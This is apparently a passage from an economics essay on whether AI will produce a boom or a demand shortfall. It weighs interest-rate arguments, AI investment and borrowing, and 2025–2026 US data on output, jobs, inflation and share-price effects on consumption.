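Bond prices reflect the views of people with money at stake, so some economists have used them to forecast AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarises an argument by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish that real interest rates should rise before an AI boom, because people who expect to be much richer later would rather borrow than save now. Rates should also rise if people think AI might kill everyone, since they would have less reason to save. Rates had not risen that far, so Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI for some time.

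A standard formula for the real interest rate makes the argument precise:

r ≈ ρ + θ × g

where ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth in consumption they expect, and θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its usefulness as they get richer. With an impatience of 1% and θ equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% gives about 31%.

Investors are rarely certain, though. Suppose they think growth might jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time. The real rate on a ten-year loan then depends on how likely they think that is:

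| Chance of explosive growth in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

A low rate is therefore strong evidence that investors don't firmly expect explosive growth soon. It is weak evidence about whether they give it a 10% chance, because other forces that move rates could easily hide a rise of less than a point.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) added share prices to the test. If investors expected AI to replace most workers, companies that AI could replace should lose value, while AI companies and the things AI needs should gain. This helps distinguish expectations about AI from unrelated changes in interest rates. Share prices don't help much in identifying a demand limit, since AI companies could be worth a great deal for years before a bottleneck.

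The demand bottleneck makes low interest rates ambiguous. Suppose investors think AI will soon be able to do most work but that growth will stall when consumers run short of income. They might expect the natural rate to go from 1% to 2% for ten years and then drop to 0.5% for twenty. The average over thirty years is still 1%, so the thirty-year rate would not change, leaving aside the extra return that lenders want for long loans. The ten-year rate would rise by one point, so a ten-year rate above the thirty-year rate could reveal the expected stall. But Fornaro and Wolf's slump would also produce such a gap, since their natural rate rises with the investment boom and falls afterwards.

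Who gets the extra income also matters. Chow and colleagues' argument applies to someone who expects to be richer, but a worker who expects to lose her job will save more. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), automation moves income to people in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand because people expect this. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

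In the later model, the extra return that investors want for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Capital would then earn a very high return in a booming economy while government bonds paid almost nothing. An economist who looked only at bonds might conclude that demand was weak, so it is safer to track the return on shares and machines as well. A true spending shortfall should lower both that return and the return on bonds.

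Some market evidence suggests that news about AI lowers long-term rates. The investment firm PIMCO, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?*, cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi on how bond yields move around the release of new AI models. PIMCO thinks AI could lower the natural rate for some years because worried people save more and investors expect governments' finances to improve. It has an interest in this conclusion because it manages a lot of money in bonds, whose prices rise when yields fall. The evidence on yields is also limited, because there have been few major releases and other news arrives in the same weeks.

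Companies' investment plans imply another forecast. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from the $380 billion that the five largest US technology firms invested in 2025, which forecasters expected to roughly double in 2026. Firms that spend this much risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the planned investment makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

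Investment is useful evidence because it measures what firms are willing to bet on, but each firm is betting partly on beating its rivals. The BIS says that companies may be investing so heavily because they expect only a few winners, and that the sector as a whole could then lose money even if every company had a sensible plan. High investment can therefore show that firms expect customers without showing whether there will be enough for all of them.

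## What do the data of 2025 and 2026 show?

At the end of 2026 the US economy showed few signs of a general glut. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026), and unemployment was 4.0% in November. But a good part of the spending came from companies building data centres and from shareholders made richer by AI stocks. Both groups were counting on profits that AI companies had yet to earn. An oil shock also raised inflation that year, which makes it harder to tell how strong demand was.

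### The building boom and who pays for it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. The BIS put AI-related investment by the five largest data-centre operators at more than $1 trillion over the two years.

The companies' spending has outgrown their earnings, so they have started to borrow. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly, had about $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related firms in 2025, up from almost none in 2016.

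In the example of the island with the jar, AI companies correspond to the toolmakers who borrow what other people save. Their heavy borrowing turns a large pool of savings into spending, which is a good reason not to expect a glut in 2026. The borrowing is weaker evidence about later years, because lenders can be wrong about AI companies' future sales.

Economists disagree about how dangerous the debt is. Early in 2026, *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, found that American firms as a whole could still pay for most of their investment out of profits. By June, the BIS reported that investors had begun to demand higher interest from some AI firms. It also warned that companies often lease data centres from third parties on long contracts with exit clauses, which leaves some of the risk with builders and lenders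 who are less able to bear it.

### How much of it counts as American output

Data centres are full of foreign chips. If a company buys $100 of servers and $60 of the price goes to Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $60 and US output rises by only $40.

Estimates of how much AI contributed to growth in 2025 vary widely, partly for this reason. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of the year without investment in data centres and information processing, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. His calculation removes the investment but keeps the imports that came with it, so it exaggerates how much the economy relied on AI. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI added almost nothing to growth that year, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically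 zero to US economic growth last year*. The BIS cites estimates of about one percentage point.

EPI also pointed out that companies bought computers and software long before the AI boom. This investment added about 0.4 percentage points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019. In the first half of 2025 it added 0.76 points, so only about 0.35 points were unusual, and imports would reduce that further.

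AI's contribution was clearer in 2026. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The Dutch bank ING calculated that investment in computing and software accounted for 44% of growth over the year to the second quarter, or 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips.

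In the third quarter, US consumption and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8%, while output grew at 4.3%. Net exports subtracted 3.21 points from output growth, according to 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, a Chinese news report on the figures. Consumption and private fixed investment added about 5 points, so government spending and inventories must have contributed roughly 2.5.

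James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that rising inventories were the main difference from the previous quarter in the first GDP estimate. The headline figures don't show whether the extra stock was goods that shops failed to sell or, since imports also surged, chips waiting for a data centre with electricity.

### Shortages inside the AI sector

Prices suggest that AI companies' shortages of chips, electricity and grid equipment are real. Aldasoro and colleagues report that US export prices for goods with a lot of AI content rose markedly over two years, while prices for other goods fell or barely changed. AI firms had raised their investment far more than the chip makers who supply them had. The BIS also reports that demand for computing power is pushing up electricity prices.

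Sales and prices both rose, and the profits went to the owners of the scarce inputs. Five firms earned 43% of South Korea's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

The war in the Gulf may have made some of these shortages worse. Chip factories need helium for cooling and cleaning, and several Asian countries buy much of their helium from Qatar, whose exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Some large Asian technology companies said they had enough in stock to avoid immediate trouble. Other shortages began before the war. Makers of gas turbines for power stations already had order backlogs of three to five years.

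These shortages are in a small part of the economy. US spending on data centres, the equipment in them and factories for computer hardware is about 0.8% of output by Aldasoro and colleagues' count, and AI investment is about 2% by the broader measure that Flight used. An industry of that size can run short of inputs whether the rest of the economy is booming or in recession.

The chip shortage also cannot show who would buy the output after wide automation. Companies order chips today because they expect to sell AI to firms and households, and American workers still receive more than half of national income. If machines did most of the work, the same orders would make sense only if owners, governments or other AI companies replaced the workers' spending, which has not yet been tested.

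### Does spending on AI grow as it gets cheaper?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. If customers had kept buying the same amount of AI, spending on AI would have fallen by 92% in a year.

The four companies' planned investment instead grew about 1.8-fold between 2025 and 2026, enough to buy about 23 times as much AI at a constant level of ability. By Quiggin's test this implies an elasticity of about 1.2, above the 1 that explosive growth requires. Industry forecasts have worldwide AI investment rising from $500 billion a year to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion a year by 2030. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, that would also imply an elasticity of about 1.2.

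The number is fragile, however, because people also buy more AI for reasons other than price, such as hearing about it from colleagues or finding that it can now do their particular job. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. By November, about 41% used it for work, according to a survey cited in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026).

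| Assumption | Growth in use due to lower prices | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls 13-fold, and price explains all the growth in use | 23 times | 1.2 |
| Cost falls 13-fold, but use would have doubled anyway | 12 times | just under 1 |
| Cost falls only 3-fold, and price explains all the growth in use | 5 times | 1.5 |

The last row allows for the extra computing that newer models may use on each task. In every row, the elasticity is above 1 only if spending grew by more than it would have at unchanged prices. Spending grew 1.8-fold, so if demand would have doubled at unchanged prices, the elasticity is below 1.

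Investment is also a poor measure of what customers spend, because it reflects what AI companies expect to sell, and some of the sector's revenue comes from the circular deals in which suppliers fund their own buyers. The safest conclusion is that AI has so far taken a growing share of spending as it got cheaper. Light's share of British spending also grew as light got cheaper between 1800 and 1900, by Tsao and colleagues' figures, and then collapsed.

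### Share prices and consumption

The economist Menzie Chinn's *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising share prices produced about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025. The estimate assumes that households spend about 2.7 cents a year out of each extra dollar of share wealth. Americans consume roughly $21 trillion a year, so half of the 2% growth is about $210 billion. At 2.7 cents per dollar, that would take nearly $8 trillion of extra share wealth.

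Bayraktar got a lower figure of 1.6 cents of spending for each dollar that expected AI profits add to share values. The richest tenth of households own 87.4% of shares, and Bayraktar assumed that they spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, while everyone else owns 12.6% and spends 7.5 cents. That gives 0.7 + 0.9, or about 1.6 cents. But those spending rates come from a Federal Reserve study that compared the top fifth of households by income with the rest. If the top fifth owned 94% of shares, the answer would be about 1.2 cents.

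EPI used the more common figure of 2 cents to estimate the effect of a fall in share prices. Shares were trading at about 40 times earnings, and a return to 30 would cost households roughly $10 trillion.

| Estimate | Spent per dollar of share wealth | Fall in consumption if shares lose $10 trillion | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayraktar | 1.6 cents | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| EPI | 2 cents | $200 billion | 0.65% |
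| Bigot and Espic | 2.7 cents | $270 billion | 0.9% |

The 1.6 cents is spending from a dollar of wealth, while the 20 cents that owners spend in Imas's illustration is from a dollar of income, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that owners hoard nearly everything. Suppose investors pay $25 for a share that earns $1 a year. A lasting rise of $1 in yearly profit then adds $25 of wealth and about 40 cents of yearly consumption, which is twice Imas's figure. Much of that consumption would disappear if investors became less optimistic, even if the profit continued.

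Bayraktar also tried to estimate whether AI was raising or lowering total consumption. He started with the 1.6 cents, added half a cent for higher wages in general and subtracted 2.5 cents for the losses of workers whom AI can replace, which left a small negative number. He assumed both wage figures because nobody has measured them, and the result can be positive or negative within his range of plausible values.

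### Jobs, wages and profits

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because 178,000 people left the labour force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and thought firms had run out of people to hire.

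A low unemployment rate is good evidence that the United States was not in a broad slump. The evidence is a little weaker because the labour force shrank by about a million people over the year, and people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. But even if all million had stayed and failed to find work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%, which is still low.

Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs in November, while manufacturing added 13,000 with help from AI investment. An economy shifting from consumer goods to machines would show this pattern, but one month of data is much too little to establish such a shift.

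The evidence on displaced workers is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025 employment grew about 0.8 percentage points less in the US sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. They also found that unemployment rose by 0.75 points in countries well prepared for AI and stayed flat elsewhere, though the well-prepared countries tend to be rich and differ in many other ways. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But a Statistics Canada study in November found that hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

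Even a clear gap of this kind would not by itself mean weak demand, but it would help show whether AI is moving income away from workers. The arguments of Sismondi and of Fornaro and Wolf start from such a shift.

The labour share has moved little so far. It was 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, against about 55% in recent years. EPI found that in 2024 and 2025 workers at non-financial companies won back two of the five points they had lost to profits between 2019 and 2023. Profits have grown fast since then, rising by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, measured at annual rates. The third-quarter rise equals roughly two fifths of that quarter's increase in output at current prices. Profits swing a lot from quarter to quarter, and the total includes what American firms earn abroad, so it will take several more quarters to tell whether the labour share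 is falling.

### Inflation and interest rates

The Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices was 3.8% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, and 3.3% higher without food and energy (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). High inflation with low unemployment normally suggests that spending is pressing against supply, but much of this inflation has come from oil.

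The war with Iran began in late February and closed the Strait of Hormuz, cutting the world's crude oil supply by about 13%, a bigger loss than in the oil crises of the 1970s. The price of oil rose 67% in under two weeks, to a peak of $120 a barrel. Prices of plastics and fertilisers rose by half. Taking food and energy out of the price index removes only the direct effect, because higher fuel and plastics prices also raise the cost of making and delivering other things.

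The timing supports this explanation. In the third quarter, after the worst of the shock, US consumer prices rose at an annual rate of only 2.1%, or 2.5% without food and energy. Much of the 3.8% therefore seems to come from earlier in the year. But prices rose 0.3% in October, which is close to 4% a year, so inflation may be picking up again for other reasons.

Hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less. Fornaro and Wolf predicted falling real pay and rising prices in the first phase of automation, but an oil shock produces the same combination. If automation were the cause, real pay should fall most in occupations whose work AI can do, whereas higher fuel prices would lower it for nearly everyone.

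Interest rates are no easier to interpret. The BIS noted that real short-term rates fell after the war began, because investors expected inflation to rise by more than central banks would raise rates. A falling real rate is one sign of a spending shortfall, but this fall was not caused by savers failing to find borrowers. Long-term rates rose, partly because investors worried about government debt. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate even after the weak November jobs figures, which puts it far from the lower bound.

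Consumers showed a hint of caution in October. Personal income rose by 0.7%, but consumers bought no more than in September after adjusting for inflation, and the share of income they saved rose from 3.6% to 4.1%. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports estimates from early data that output growth would slow to 2.9% in the fourth quarter. That is far below 30% and a little below the 3.1% that Hamilton gives as the American average since 1947.

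### What a fall in AI investment would show

Suppose AI investment fell by $300 billion a year, and a third of that money had been spent on imports. American firms would lose $200 billion of orders. If shares also lost $10 trillion in value, consumption would fall by another $270 billion at Bigot and Espic's rate of 2.7 cents per dollar. The two losses total about 1.5% of output, before any knock-on effects or help from the central bank, and more than half of that is reduced spending by shareholders. Chinn considered a milder case, in which share values fell by $3 trillion late in 2026 and did not recover. At 2.7 cents per dollar, consumption would fall by about $80 billion. He concluded that the fall in share values would not by itself turn growth negative.

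The journalist Matthew Yglesias objects to this kind of subtraction. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026), he argues that the resources now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. Housing gives his argument some support. High mortgage rates have hurt home building, and investment in housing fell in six of the seven quarters to September 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). If AI companies stopped building and interest rates fell, some of their builders and electricians could go back to building houses. Say expected this kind of movement between industries to correct a glut, though here a central bank would help by lowering interest rates.

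A fall in AI investment would therefore test Say's argument better than the boom can. If house building and other investment replaced it within a year or two, the AI companies had mainly been competing for scarce resources. If unemployment stayed high after large cuts in interest rates, the boom had probably been hiding a shortage of spending. But with inflation near 4%, the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut rates, and the resulting recession would reflect oil and monetary policy more than how much owners want to save. Defaults among the sector's contractors and lenders could also cause a recession on their own.

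The reason for the fall would matter as much as its effects. Companies might cut back because they couldn't get electricity or loans. EPI points out that AI could make the economy much more productive and still earn little profit if competition passed the gains on to customers. Shares would then crash even though the technology had worked. If the rent on computing power fell while companies used less of it, weak demand would be the better explanation, as it was when telecoms firms in the 1990s laid more cable than anyone needed.

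Even that would not be the demand bottleneck Rungcharoenkitkul describes, because American workers still receive about 54% of income and automation has hardly begun to shrink the consumer market.
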